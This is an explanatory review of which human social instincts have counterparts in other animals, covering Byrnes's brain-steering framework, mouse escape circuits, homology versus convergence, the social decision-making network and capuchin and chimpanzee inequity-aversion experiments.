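# Which Human Social Instincts Are Shared with Other Animals, and What Animal Models Can Tell Us About Them

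## The question and the parts of the brain it concerns

Human social instincts are the innate reactions and drives that shape how people behave towards one another. Researchers have argued for an innate basis to compassion, spite, shame, the wish for esteem and the urge to punish a cheat, none of which would serve an animal that lived alone. Hunger and the fear of falling are also innate, but they are not social instincts because they would be useful to a solitary animal. The term also excludes habits and beliefs that people acquire during life, though these are hard to separate from instincts in practice because every adult has both. *Central questions for social neuroscience research* (2026), an editorial in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, lists the split between innate and learned parts of social states among the questions that the field is only beginning to answer.

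Most of these instincts have an apparent counterpart in another species. Rats will open a restrainer to free a companion, macaques live under strict rank orders, and chimpanzees often make up after a fight. How deep the similarity goes is a separate question for each behaviour. The answer matters in practice because neuroscientists can record from, silence and stimulate small groups of neurons in a mouse, which they can almost never do in a person. They therefore use the mouse as a model organism, a species studied in place of another. If mice and people share a social instinct, work on mice might describe it in great detail, perhaps completely enough for an engineer to build a copy. A description that complete is a specification, and it is far from clear how much of one animal data could supply.

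### Five brain regions and six species

The brainstem is the stalk that joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It regulates breathing and heart rate, and its upper end, the midbrain, turns the eyes and head towards sudden sights and sounds. The hypothalamus, about the size of an almond in humans, sits just in front of the brainstem at the base of the brain. It controls hunger, thirst, body temperature and the release of hormones, and in mice small groups of its neurons can trigger mating, parental care or attack.

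The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people rely on for perception, language and planning. Beneath it lies the striatum, a large mass of cells that learns which actions and situations lead to reward. The chemical messenger dopamine is one of the main signals that drive this learning. The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe, links sights, sounds and smells to danger and other important outcomes. All mammals have these regions, although the cortex makes up a far larger share of the brain in humans than in mice.

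The species most relevant here vary widely in how closely they are related to humans. Fossils and genetic differences between living species give approximate dates for when each lineage split from the human one. Estimates differ by several million years, and by more for the oldest split.

| Line that split from the human one | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Mouse (and rat) | 90 million years ago |
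| Marmoset, a small South American monkey | 40–45 million years ago |
| Macaque, a monkey of Asia and North Africa | 25–30 million years ago |
| Chimpanzee and bonobo | 6–8 million years ago |

Chimpanzees and bonobos split from each other only one to two million years ago, so they are equally close relatives of humans, but their social lives differ a good deal. Male chimpanzees dominate females and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, while female bonobos often outrank males. None of the living species is an ancestor of any other, and the mouse line has been changing for as long as the human line since the two split. When two species behave alike, they may have inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

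### Byrnes's proposal

Most comparative research does not need a buildable description. The demand for one comes largely from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute who works on AI safety. He is interested in future AI systems that would learn roughly as brains do. Such a system needs a reward function, the part of the program that scores outcomes as good or bad, and programmers can write it however they like. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he calls the choice of that function by far the most important point at which to intervene. He looks to human drives for ideas but does not want them copied wholesale, because human instincts include bloodlust and status-seeking and have only ever operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed.

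*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026), a preprint first posted in 2024 with a third version dated 27 May 2026, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem comprises the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas. Its connections start out random, and experience then shapes them. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. Among other things, it sends the Learning Subsystem signals that mark some outcomes as good, such as eating when hungry, and others as bad, such as pain. Byrnes treats these innate drives together as roughly the brain's reward function, with the social instincts as one group of terms in it.

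The division resembles the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s, in which a mammalian brain evolved on top of a reptilian one. Neuroscientists have since discarded that theory, and Byrnes does not adopt its evolutionary story. In his account, the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago.

This division raises a problem. Suppose a woman hears that a colleague called her stupid. Her understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in her cortex. That pattern formed through learning, so her genes could not have specified which neurons would take part. Yet the remark hurts almost at once. If the hurt originates in the Steering Subsystem, which has no access to words, colleagues or reputations, then something must connect the learned pattern to the innate reaction. Byrnes borrows the name "symbol grounding problem" for this puzzle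 and devotes most of the preprint to trying to solve it.

His answer starts with crude detectors in the brainstem, which respond to simple sensory patterns such as the skittering of a spider. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that nearly all animals have similar detectors for members of their own species, which respond to cues such as faces, gaits, voices and smells. These set off what Byrnes has called the "social attention reflex" since April 2026. Learning then widens the range of triggers. Groups of cells in the amygdala and nearby areas, which he calls "short-term predictors", use the innate reaction as a teaching signal to learn which concepts in the cortex go with it. That is why a person can flinch when told about a spider they cannot see.

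Representing other people's feelings takes a further step. The May 2026 version describes a predictor called the "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of the state of one's own body). It learns only while a person is attending to their own bodily feelings, so it comes to respond to concepts such as pain or happiness. When the social attention reflex fires, it cuts off attention to the body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling-concept active in the cortex at that moment tends to come from thoughts about the person in view. A gate opens and lets the predictor's signal reach the Steering Subsystem, where it represents the other person's pain instead of one's own.

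Byrnes's main example of an instinct built from these pieces is a "compassion / spite circuit". Let *P* be the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel. Let *F* be +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and let *A* be the momentary jump in arousal, which tracks how much the encounter matters. The circuit then produces a reward of roughly

*R* = *F* × *P* × *A*.

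A friend's pain is unpleasant, an enemy's pain is pleasant, and a boss's displeasure matters more than a neighbour's. Byrnes presents the circuit in words and diagrams, without numbers, and the product is the shortest formula that fits his description. He also derives a second drive from the same circuit. It fires most strongly when another person makes eye contact or says hello, and that person is then usually thinking about whoever they are looking at. Over time the reward attaches to being liked and admired, which Byrnes regards as central to status-seeking and norm-following.

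### Doubts about the framework

All of this is one researcher's framework. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* agrees with Byrnes that the way the hardwired part of the brain trains the learning part holds lessons for AI, but that agreement doesn't test the circuits he proposes. Byrnes's own confidence falls as the argument proceeds. He regards the two subsystems as settled, feels "pretty good" about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings, and calls the particular social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

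The part he regards as settled is also open to dispute. Developmental psychologists in the "core knowledge" tradition hold that infants start out with some understanding of objects, number and other agents. If the cortex does contain innate social content, the grounding problem is smaller, and less needs to be explained by the hypothalamus and brainstem. Such content would also strengthen the case for looking in the cortex for what is new in human social life.

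Nobody has identified the cells behind the social attention reflex. Byrnes's best guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. But in April 2026 he deleted a remark favouring the medial over the lateral hypothalamus as the next place to look, and said that he was guessing.

A reader of the online version objected that thinking "she is happy" may resemble thinking "I am happy" without much resembling happiness itself. If the thought were close enough to happiness to produce a reward, people could presumably please themselves all day by imagining happy friends. Byrnes replied that what people know limits what they can think, so someone who knows a friend is miserable cannot simply think otherwise. He added that his belief rests partly on details of brain algorithms that he does not want to discuss in public, so outsiders cannot check that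 part of the argument.

The animal evidence is suggestive at most. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that also helped another rat, and released trapped rats only when on friendly terms with them. He concedes that neither result requires his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's contented squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way on spite, meaning whether rats go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike, as opposed to threatening or attacking it on the spot.

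### What a specification contains

The standard that Byrnes sets is "legible pseudocode", a recipe in plain steps that fits observed behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and matches what neurons actually do. For any one drive, that comes to five entries:

1. **Trigger:** the sights, sounds, smells or thoughts that set the drive off.
2. **Computation:** how the circuit combines those triggers with other information.
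3. **Output:** a reward, a change in arousal, a hormone, a reflex, or some mixture.
4. **Strengths:** how much each term counts, and how the drive fares against competing ones.
5. **Coupling to learning:** how experience changes the drive, and what the drive teaches the rest of the brain.

No human social drive has all five. A mouse's innate escape from a looming shadow comes closer and shows what a good entry looks like, though it has little to do with social life.

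*Optical dopamine monitoring with dLight1 reveals mesolimbic phenotypes in a mouse model* describes a typical version of the test, in which a disc appears on a screen above the mouse and grows from 5 to 50 degrees of its visual field five times, with one-second pauses, mimicking a descending bird of prey. The mouse typically runs to a shelter in the arena or freezes. According to the summary of the circuit in *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes*, cells in the retina send the signal straight to the superior colliculus, a layered structure on the roof of the midbrain, where the activity of excitatory neurons tracks how conspicuous the threat is.

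Those neurons excite others in the periaqueductal grey, a region around the fluid-filled channel at the centre of the midbrain, and the computation happens at this junction. In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018) recorded and manipulated both groups of neurons in freely moving mice and mapped the connections between them. The connection was weak and unreliable, yet the mice needed it to escape. It works as a threshold. Faint signals from the colliculus mostly die out there, but strong ones get through because the collicular neurons excite one another, which keeps the signal going, and because rapid firing briefly strengthens the connection. In the paper's model, behaviour depends on the distance between the current level of threat and the level needed for escape.

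The colliculus sends its output along at least two routes. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to two separate groups of neurons in the colliculus, each with its own pathway. The colliculus also connects to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain source of dopamine. One pathway from there leads to the amygdala and another to the lower part of the striatum, and both can modify escape.

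Strengths are harder to determine, but researchers have measured some of them. Mice flee less often from a pale disc than from a dark one. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, mice escaped from low-contrast discs 37.3% of the time on average. When the researchers silenced inhibitory neurons in a small visual nucleus called the ventral lateral geniculate, the figure rose to 81.9%. The same mice spent more time in the shelter and bolted more often for no visible reason, so silencing these neurons seems to have made them more anxious in general as well as more responsive to the disc. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports that inhibitory neurons inside the periaqueductal grey itself, which fire continuously, also restrain escape. When the Sainsbury Wellcome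 Centre described its researchers' 2018 work, they did not yet know how the brain sets the threshold.

The entry for learning has the least evidence behind it. Mice can learn to suppress their escape from looming discs, and *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* names the superior colliculus as one possible site of the change. Activity there falls after repeated exposure, but no one has tested whether that fall is the same thing as the learned suppression. A mouse also has to remember where the shelter is, and *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a 2019 review by Evans, Stempel and colleagues, treats escape as a decision that combines the senses with memory and internal states.

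People's escape decisions depend on more than whether a growing shadow crosses a threshold. Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, put 59 people in virtual reality with 13 natural threats. Whether and when they fled depended on the time left before impact, what the threat was, where it seemed to be heading and stable traits of the person. Their choices also showed signs of planning. Brain imaging shows that the human periaqueductal grey responds more to approaching threats than to receding ones, but it cannot show whether neurons there work as a threshold, as they do in mice.

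Learning is the least developed part of the account of the escape circuit, but Byrnes discusses it in some detail for the compassion / spite circuit. In most other respects, the escape circuit is better understood. Byrnes says almost nothing about strengths, and the trigger and computation he proposes are hypotheses without known cells. The mouse work may still bear on social behaviour, since the periaqueductal grey also takes part in fighting, and the researchers suggest that a similar mechanism could control the decision to fight an opponent. Byrnes suggests locating the social attention reflex with the method used for escape, which is to find one innate detector of the animal's own kind, such as the one for faces, trace where its neurons send their signals, and study those targets one by one.

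## Homology, convergence and analogy between species

Byrnes's proposed search for the social attention reflex would have to take place in an animal, because tracing neurons usually requires injecting the brain and later slicing it. The result would apply to people only if humans and that animal share the reflex, and two species can share something in more than one sense.

Homology is similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor. Convergence is similarity that evolved separately in two lineages. Analogy is similarity of function, whatever its origin, so homologous and convergent traits can both be analogous. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals inherited the limb from an early four-limbed ancestor. That ancestor could not fly, and the limbs evolved into wings separately, so they are convergent as wings. They are also analogous, because both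 are used for flight.

Comparing brains requires the same care. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the mammalian brain, helps to restrain impulses and plan ahead. In birds, the nidopallium caudolaterale has a similar function. *Wolf–Dog–Human*, a review of companionship between the three species, calls these two regions analogous but the older social circuits beneath them homologous in birds and mammals.

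A behaviour, the circuit that produces it and the cells in that circuit can also have different histories. Sea slugs offer clear examples because researchers can recognise individual neurons from one animal to the next. The hooded nudibranch (*Melibe leonina*) and the giant nudibranch (*Dendronotus iris*) both swim by bending the body left and right, and the behaviour is homologous. But Sakurai and Katz found that the neurons that produce the rhythm connect differently in the two species (*Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, 2017). When they blocked some of the giant nudibranch's connections with curare, a paralysing poison, the swimming rhythm stopped. They then used electrodes to create artificial connections copied from the hooded species, and the brain produced an alternating rhythm again (Innovations Report,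 *Georgia State neuroscientists rewire brain of 1 species to have connectivity*).

Homologous cells can also take on a role in a new behaviour. Some sea slugs swim by bending up and down, using a circuit that includes a neuron called C2. According to *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues*, C2 also exists in three kinds of slug that cannot swim this way, so the group's common ancestor probably had it. The swim occurs on scattered branches of the family tree and probably evolved several times, each time from neurons that already did something else. In one species that swims this way, C2 also helps suppress feeding.

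### How researchers test for homology

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers infer what an ancestor had by comparing living species. O'Connell and Hofmann (2011), in *The Vertebrate Mesolimbic Reward System and Social Behavior Network*, relied on four kinds of evidence when they compared the brains of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and bony fish:

- **Position:** whether the region sits in the same place relative to its neighbours.
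- **Connections:** whether it receives signals from, and sends them to, the same other regions.
- **Chemistry and gene expression:** whether its cells contain the same messengers and receptors and switch on the same genes. Matching single cell types by their genes is a finer version of this test.
- **Development:** whether it grows from the same part of the embryo.

A fifth test is whether species on the branches in between also have the trait. If mice, marmosets, macaques and chimpanzees all have a brain region that humans have, inheritance from a common ancestor is by far the simplest explanation.

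These tests can disagree. The basolateral amygdala is hard to identify in bony fish because their forebrain folds outwards as it develops, so regions that lie close together in a mammal end up far apart and position is a poor guide. The best candidate is a patch in the upper part of the forebrain. It receives smell and other sensory signals, and in two fish species its cells switch on *Lhx9*, a gene that also marks the mammalian region. Damage to the patch impairs emotional learning, but O'Connell and Hofmann treat that as evidence of similar function, not of homology. They stress that homologous regions can do different jobs and that unrelated regions can do the same one.

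Homology can also be partial, when only some components of a structure come from the common ancestor. For example, one forebrain region in fish has chemical features of both the mammalian striatum and the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most associated with reward.

### The social behaviour network and its extension

The best-known claim that vertebrates share a social brain grew out of work on mating in hamsters. In male Syrian hamsters, smells and sex hormones act together on the medial extended amygdala, a group of cells that includes the medial amygdala. Newman (1999), in *The medial extended amygdala in male reproductive behavior*, argued that this mating circuit is part of a larger "social behaviour network" that also controls female sexual behaviour, parental care and several kinds of aggression. A region in the network must take part in several forms of social behaviour,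 have two-way connections with the other members and contain receptors for sex hormones. Seven regions met these criteria in mammals. Goodson (2005), in *The Vertebrate Social Behavior Network*, argued that birds and bony fish have a homologous core network.

O'Connell and Hofmann then combined this network with the mesolimbic reward system, which assesses how important a stimulus is and reinforces useful responses to it. They reasoned that an animal will not keep courting, fighting or feeding its young unless doing so is rewarding in some way. They called the combined network the "social decision-making network".

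| Part of the combined network | Regions |
|---|---|
| Social behaviour network only | Preoptic area, anterior hypothalamus, ventromedial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey, medial amygdala |
| Both | Lateral septum, bed nucleus of the stria terminalis |
| Reward system only | Nucleus accumbens, striatum, ventral pallidum, basolateral amygdala, hippocampus, ventral tegmental area |

They concluded that early vertebrates already had most of these regions. When the pair published a further comparison in *Science* in 2012, Scientific American's *Brains' Social Network Formula Dates Back Hundreds of Millions of Years* reported Hofmann's estimate that the shared circuitry is at least 450 million years old.

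There is much less evidence outside mammals. In bony fish, O'Connell and Hofmann could not identify a ventral pallidum or distinguish the medial amygdala from the bed nucleus. They had no data on the function of the anterior hypothalamus in birds, amphibians or bony fish. They wrote that the similarities "suggest, but do not prove" a common origin.

Goodson and Kingsbury (2013), in *What's In a Name?*, argued that some of the homologies are only partial. In fish and amphibians, the preoptic area contains the main groups of cells that make oxytocin and vasopressin, two related messengers that play a large part in social behaviour. In other vertebrates, those cells lie in the hypothalamus. Researchers also had almost no data on what the added reward regions do in the social behaviour of fish, amphibians and reptiles. Goodson and Kingsbury accepted the combined network for mammals because they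 found the evidence strong, and thought it a good framework for testing ideas in other groups. Kabelik (2018) later reported evidence for a working version of the network in reptiles.

Mice and humans are both mammals, so the dispute about fish matters little when comparing them. The network shows researchers where to look in the brain for the basis of human social instincts, but little about what the circuits compute. In mammals the preoptic area, for example, takes part in fighting between males, male mating and maternal care, so finding it in two species does not show which behaviours they share. The criteria for including regions in the network also came from research on sex, aggression and parenting, so they leave open whether the same regions have anything to do with fairness or reputation.

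### The argument behind most animal models

Researchers seldom spell out the reasoning that takes them from an animal's circuit to a human one, but it usually has this form:

1. The behaviour occurs in both the animal and humans.
2. Their common ancestor already had it.
3. The same circuit still produces it in both.
4. So a description of the animal's circuit also describes the human one.

Showing that a behaviour occurs in both species is harder than it seems, as a study of octopuses and MDMA (ecstasy) illustrates. MDMA makes people feel more sociable, partly by releasing the brain messenger serotonin. Octopuses are largely solitary, and their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago. In *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, Edsinger and Dölen (2018) let four octopuses explore a tank with three chambers. One side chamber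 held an object and the other a familiar male, each inside a perforated container. After a dose of MDMA, the octopuses spent longer near the male and touched his container with the undersides of their arms. The researchers concluded that evolution had conserved the drug's social effect.

Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in a commentary on the paper, pointed out that the experiment had no placebo group. Three of the four octopuses had also taken part in an earlier experiment in the same tank, so by the final trial they might have learned that a caged male was no threat. The published times for those three animals were identical in two supposedly separate trials. Edsinger and Dölen confirmed that they had reused the earlier trial as the baseline, which the paper did not mention. Octopuses also press the undersides of their arms against inanimate objects when they forage or play, so even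 the touching may not have been social.

A better experiment might still find that MDMA changes how octopuses approach each other. That would show that serotonin is old, which biologists already accept, but not that the common ancestor of octopuses and humans was sociable. Serotonin's social role varies between species. According to *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior*, a serotonin injection can make a slightly smaller crayfish much more willing to keep fighting a dominant one.

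Pair bonding shows that two species can share a behaviour that their common ancestor lacked. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and much of what neuroscientists know about attachment between mates comes from them. But most mammals do not live in pairs. Meadow voles, close relatives of prairie voles, generally don't, and neither do mice, chimpanzees or bonobos. This pattern makes sense if pair bonding evolved several times in mammals, including once among the ancestors of prairie voles and once among the ancestors of humans.

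Voles may still be informative about people, because separate lineages can build a new behaviour from the same inherited parts. Weitekamp (2017) notes that oxytocin is involved in pair bonds in both voles and finches, and in fathers' care of their young in both mammals and cichlid fish. The family of chemical messengers that includes oxytocin and vasopressin is certainly homologous. When researchers inserted the DNA that controls the puffer fish versions of the oxytocin and vasopressin genes into mammals, it became active in the matching neurons, those that make the mammals' own oxytocin and vasopressin. Chang, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior*, suggest that oxytocin originally reduced anxiety and made early vertebrates more tolerant of one another, and that mammals later used it in parenting and bonding. If so, voles and humans may have drawn on the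 same chemical system independently. That makes oxytocin worth studying in people, but it doesn't show which human cells respond to it or what those cells connect to.

Sakurai and Katz's work on sea slugs shows that an inherited behaviour can persist even when the circuit producing it changes. Sea slugs have far simpler nervous systems than mammals, so it would be rash to conclude that mouse and human circuits differ as much. But the finding does mean that claiming they are the same requires evidence about the circuits as well as the behaviour.

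Closely related animals can also use the same brain regions differently. *Mind the fish*, a review of zebrafish research, reproduces a comparison of three songbird species. Researchers measured c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on after being active, in birds that had just met another member of their own species. The territorial violet-eared waxbill showed more activity in the medial amygdala, lateral septum and two parts of the hypothalamus than the flock-living Angolan blue waxbill or the highly colonial zebra finch. All three species have the same network, so a map of it would not show that one is territorial and another nests in colonies.

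Even when the behaviour, its origin and the circuit all match, the animal's circuit might be only part of the human one. Mormyrid fish, for example, communicate with electrical signals. They detect these with receptors in the lateral line, a sensory system that originally evolved to help fish orient themselves and detect motion. An ordinary fish's lateral line is homologous to the mormyrid's, but even a perfect description of it would leave out electrical communication.

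Humans may have extended old circuits in the same way. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that moral disgust in humans relies largely on regions that handle pain and bodily sensation, including the amygdala, the periaqueductal grey and parts of the cortex. If so, mouse research could accurately explain how the periaqueductal grey produces a reaction without explaining how a story about a cruel stranger triggers it.

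### Counting gains and losses

When a trait appears in some species and not in others, biologists often choose between explanations by parsimony, preferring the evolutionary history with the fewest changes. Suppose marmosets and humans have a trait that macaques and chimpanzees lack, a pattern some researchers see in spontaneous helping. The marmoset line split from the human line first, then the macaque line, then the chimpanzee line.

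If the common ancestor of marmosets, macaques, chimpanzees and humans lacked the trait, two changes are enough to explain the pattern, one gain in the marmoset line and one in the human line. If that ancestor had the trait, three changes are needed, one gain before the lines split and one loss each in the macaque and chimpanzee lines. Parsimony therefore favours convergence. The same count applies to pair bonding, which is found in prairie voles and humans but not in mice and chimpanzees.

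The two histories differ by one change, and only if the original gain is counted. If an older ancestor already had the trait, the second history needs just two losses and the counts are equal. Biologists check this by looking at an outgroup, a species that split off before the others, such as a mouse in the first example. If the outgroup also lacks the trait, there is good reason to count the gain.

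The count also assumes that gaining a trait is about as likely as losing it. That is often doubtful, since losing a complicated behaviour may take only one broken component, while gaining it may take many. Let *p* be the chance that a line gains the trait and *q* the chance that a line loses it. Ignoring the lines in which nothing changes, the two-gain history has a probability of about *p*², and the history with one gain and two losses has about *p* × *q*². Inheritance is then more probable whenever

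*q*² > *p*.

If the chance of gaining a trait were 1 in 100 and the chance of losing it were 1 in 5, two gains would have a probability of 0.0001, and one gain with two losses would have a probability of 0.0004. The history with more changes would therefore be four times as likely.

Four species is also a very small sample. Adding gibbons, gorillas or more South American monkeys could change the result, because each one may add or remove a loss. The method needs a correct family tree, and it treats a trait as simply present or absent, although social behaviours usually vary by degree. Perhaps the weakest point in comparisons of social behaviour is that animals may seem to lack a trait only because the test was badly designed. If chimpanzees turn out to have the trait after all, the two explanations tie, since one needs two gains and the other needs one gain and one loss.

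### What convergent cases can teach

A convergent behaviour can show what a trait is for. If several lineages evolved pair bonding separately, researchers can look for conditions those lineages shared beforehand, such as widely scattered females or young that need two parents. Each origin is an independent piece of evidence, so a homologous trait that evolved once and was inherited by a hundred species provides only one.

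Convergence can sometimes reveal the method an animal uses to solve a problem too. Animals that feed from patches of food, such as berry bushes, have to decide when to move on as a patch runs low. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976 gives the best answer, which is to leave when the current rate of return falls to the average for the whole environment. If all patches are alike, *g*(*t*) is the food gained after time *t* in a patch and *T* is the travel time between patches, the best moment to leave, *t*\*, satisfies

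*g*′(*t*\*) = *g*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *T*).

Chang and colleagues report that this rule describes foraging well in a wide variety of organisms with very different nervous systems. They propose that primates use similar mechanisms to seek information about one another. For example, rhesus macaques choose to look at pictures of dominant monkeys over pictures of subordinate ones.

An equation like this has to be tested in each species, because different rules can produce similar behaviour. It also doesn't specify which neurons carry it out. Species with convergent behaviour might therefore help with the trigger and computation entries of a specification, but they cannot show that the human brain uses the same cells and connections. Byrnes requires his pseudocode to match real neurons, and evidence for that match would have to come from homologous circuits or from people.

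## Fairness and the objection to unequal shares

A sense of fairness combines several reactions, and an animal could have one without the others. The simplest is an objection to getting less than someone else, which researchers call disadvantageous inequity aversion. A child who protests at a sibling's better present shows it if the comparison with the sibling is what upsets the child. Advantageous inequity aversion, an objection to getting more, is harder to explain because acting on it means giving up something good. People also judge how things should be divided when they have no stake in the outcome, and may punish a stranger for cheating another stranger. The rules they apply depend partly on their culture. Nearly all the animal research concerns the objection to getting less.

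### The Fehr–Schmidt model

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put both objections into one formula. If a person receives *x* and someone else receives *y*, the value of the outcome to that person is

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The term max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the size of the gap when the person is behind, and zero otherwise. The other term is the size of the gap when the person is ahead, and zero otherwise. *α* measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and *β* how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *β* is at most *α* and less than 1. In a specification, the formula would be a candidate for the computation, and *α* and *β* would be two of the strengths.

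Economists often study these preferences with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. Accepting is worth 2 − 6*α* to the responder, because the proposer would be 6 ahead, and rejecting is worth 0. A responder whose *α* is greater than 1/3 will therefore reject the offer. An offer of 4 leaves a gap of only 2, so a responder would reject it only if their *α* were greater than 2. This matches how people tend to play, since they often reject very low offers and rarely reject nearly equal ones.

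### The capuchin experiment

The best-known test of fairness in animals is *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), by the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. They tested brown capuchins, South American monkeys that often share food. An experimenter handed a monkey a small granite rock, and the monkey had 60 seconds to return it for food. The food was a piece of cucumber or a grape, and all the monkeys preferred the grape at least 90% of the time. In preliminary tests only females reacted to unequal pay, so the main experiment used five females. Each watched what happened next door before exchanging her own rock for cucumber. Emory University (2003), where the researchers worked, published the share of exchanges the monkeys completed.

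| Condition | What happened next door | Exchanges completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner exchanged a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Partner exchanged a token for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner received a grape without exchanging anything | 20% |
| Food control | No partner; a grape went into the empty compartment | 55% |

The monkeys either kept the token or refused the cucumber, and sometimes threw one or the other out of the chamber. That was unusual, because in two years of bartering they had returned the token more than 95% of the time.

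According to Fletcher (2008), the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys were just as likely to refuse cucumber in the food control, when the grape went to nobody. They may have refused it because cucumber looks worse next to a grape, rather than because a partner got more. In *Brosnan and de Waal reply* (2004), the researchers answered that over the 25 trials of a session, refusals became more common when a partner was eating the grapes and less common when the grapes merely piled up. The original statistical test could not reach significance with five animals, so they compared the slopes of these trends and found a clear difference. But their figures suggest that they used one average per trial for each condition, which hides how much the five monkeys differed.

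The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raised a different objection in 2004, which Schweinfurth and Call, in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, summarise in their review. A capuchin who refuses the cucumber does not take the grape away from her partner, so she ends up even further behind. Let the cucumber be worth *c* and the grape *g*. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting is worth *c* − *α*(*g* − *c*) and refusing is worth −*αg*, so accepting is better by

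*c* × (1 + *α*).

The gain from accepting the cucumber is always positive, because refusing it would leave the monkey further behind her partner. The more she dislikes being behind, the more she should want the cucumber. The ultimatum game is different because rejecting an offer also costs the proposer money.

Brosnan and de Waal accepted that the monkeys could not change the division, but said they had been looking for evolutionary precursors of inequity aversion, not the full human response. They listed three: noticing that rewards differ, reacting when another individual gets a better one, and making a sacrifice to change what the other gets. Their experiment mainly concerned the second. People do not always follow the model either. In a variant of the ultimatum game called the impunity game, people often reject low offers even though the proposer keeps the money and only the responder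 loses any. Henrich's argument therefore shows that the model cannot explain the monkeys' refusals, but it leaves open whether a simpler resentment of the partner's luck could.

### Inequity or disappointment

Researchers later ran similar tests on apes, monkeys, parrots and crows, with mixed results. In December 2024, Ritov, Völter and colleagues published a meta-analysis of these experiments, *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*. They requested the raw data from 30 eligible studies and received it for 23, which covered 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. In 20 of the studies the animals exchanged tokens.

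They compared two explanations. If animals object to inequity, they should refuse more often when a partner gets a better deal. If they are disappointed instead, they should refuse more often whenever better food is visible, whoever gets it. The team fitted three statistical models, which allowed the effects to vary between species, studies and individuals. The table gives their estimates as odds ratios, where 1 means that the animals were equally likely to refuse in both kinds of trial.

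| Comparison | Studies | Animals | Odds ratio for refusal (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner got a better deal, against all other trials | 23 | 302 | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.09 |
| Better food on show, against no better food | 23 | 302 | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 0.03 |
| Better food given to partner, against better food only on show | 17 | 244 | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.99 |

The effect of inequity was not significant across all species combined, nor in chimpanzees or capuchins alone. Animals refused significantly more often when better food was on show. That comparison does not separate disappointment from inequity, because it includes trials in which the partner received the better food. The comparison in the last row does separate the two, and there the partner made no detectable difference. In equivalent tests on people, the partner did make a difference.

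The null result doesn't rule out a modest effect of the partner, since the data in the last row are compatible with an odds ratio as high as 1.41. For capuchins, that comparison rests on 30 monkeys in three studies, and the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.29. The team registered only the first model in advance. The seven missing studies probably matter little, since only one of them reported inequity aversion. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only tests in which an animal accepts or refuses a reward. This leaves out most dog studies, which count how many commands a dog obeys before it stops, and experiments in which animals choose between two divisions.

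Schweinfurth and Call looked at a wider range of capuchin tests. When the monkeys exchanged tokens, five datasets showed inequity aversion and five did not. When they pulled a bar or drawer to determine what they and a partner received, four of five datasets showed it. These pulling tasks avoid Henrich's objection because the monkey's choice can narrow the gap. When an experimenter simply handed out unequal food, none of five datasets showed inequity aversion. This is evidence against disappointment as the whole explanation, since a capuchin should find free cucumber just as disappointing, although a monkey that has worked for food may expect more. The samples were small, with a median of eight monkeys, and results tended to vary more between laboratories than within them. Monkeys with food available before or after the test were more likely to refuse unequal rewards, so hunger may explain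 some of the disagreement.

Some findings also change from one study to the next. Brosnan's 2010 experiment with chimpanzees found an effect only in males, while one she ran with Lydia Hopper and others in 2014 found it only in females. With so few animals, a difference between the sexes can easily arise by chance.

### Replacing the experimenter with a machine

Animals in these experiments may also resent the human who hands out the food. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this in nine chimpanzees in 2017. Each chimpanzee always received the worse food, from either a person or a machine, while the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room. If the chimpanzees objected to inequity, they should have refused food more often when a partner was present. Instead, they refused more often when a person delivered it, whether or not there was a partner. The researchers called this social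 disappointment, since the chimpanzees seemed to expect better treatment from someone who could have given them the better food. A later study of long-tailed macaques found something similar.

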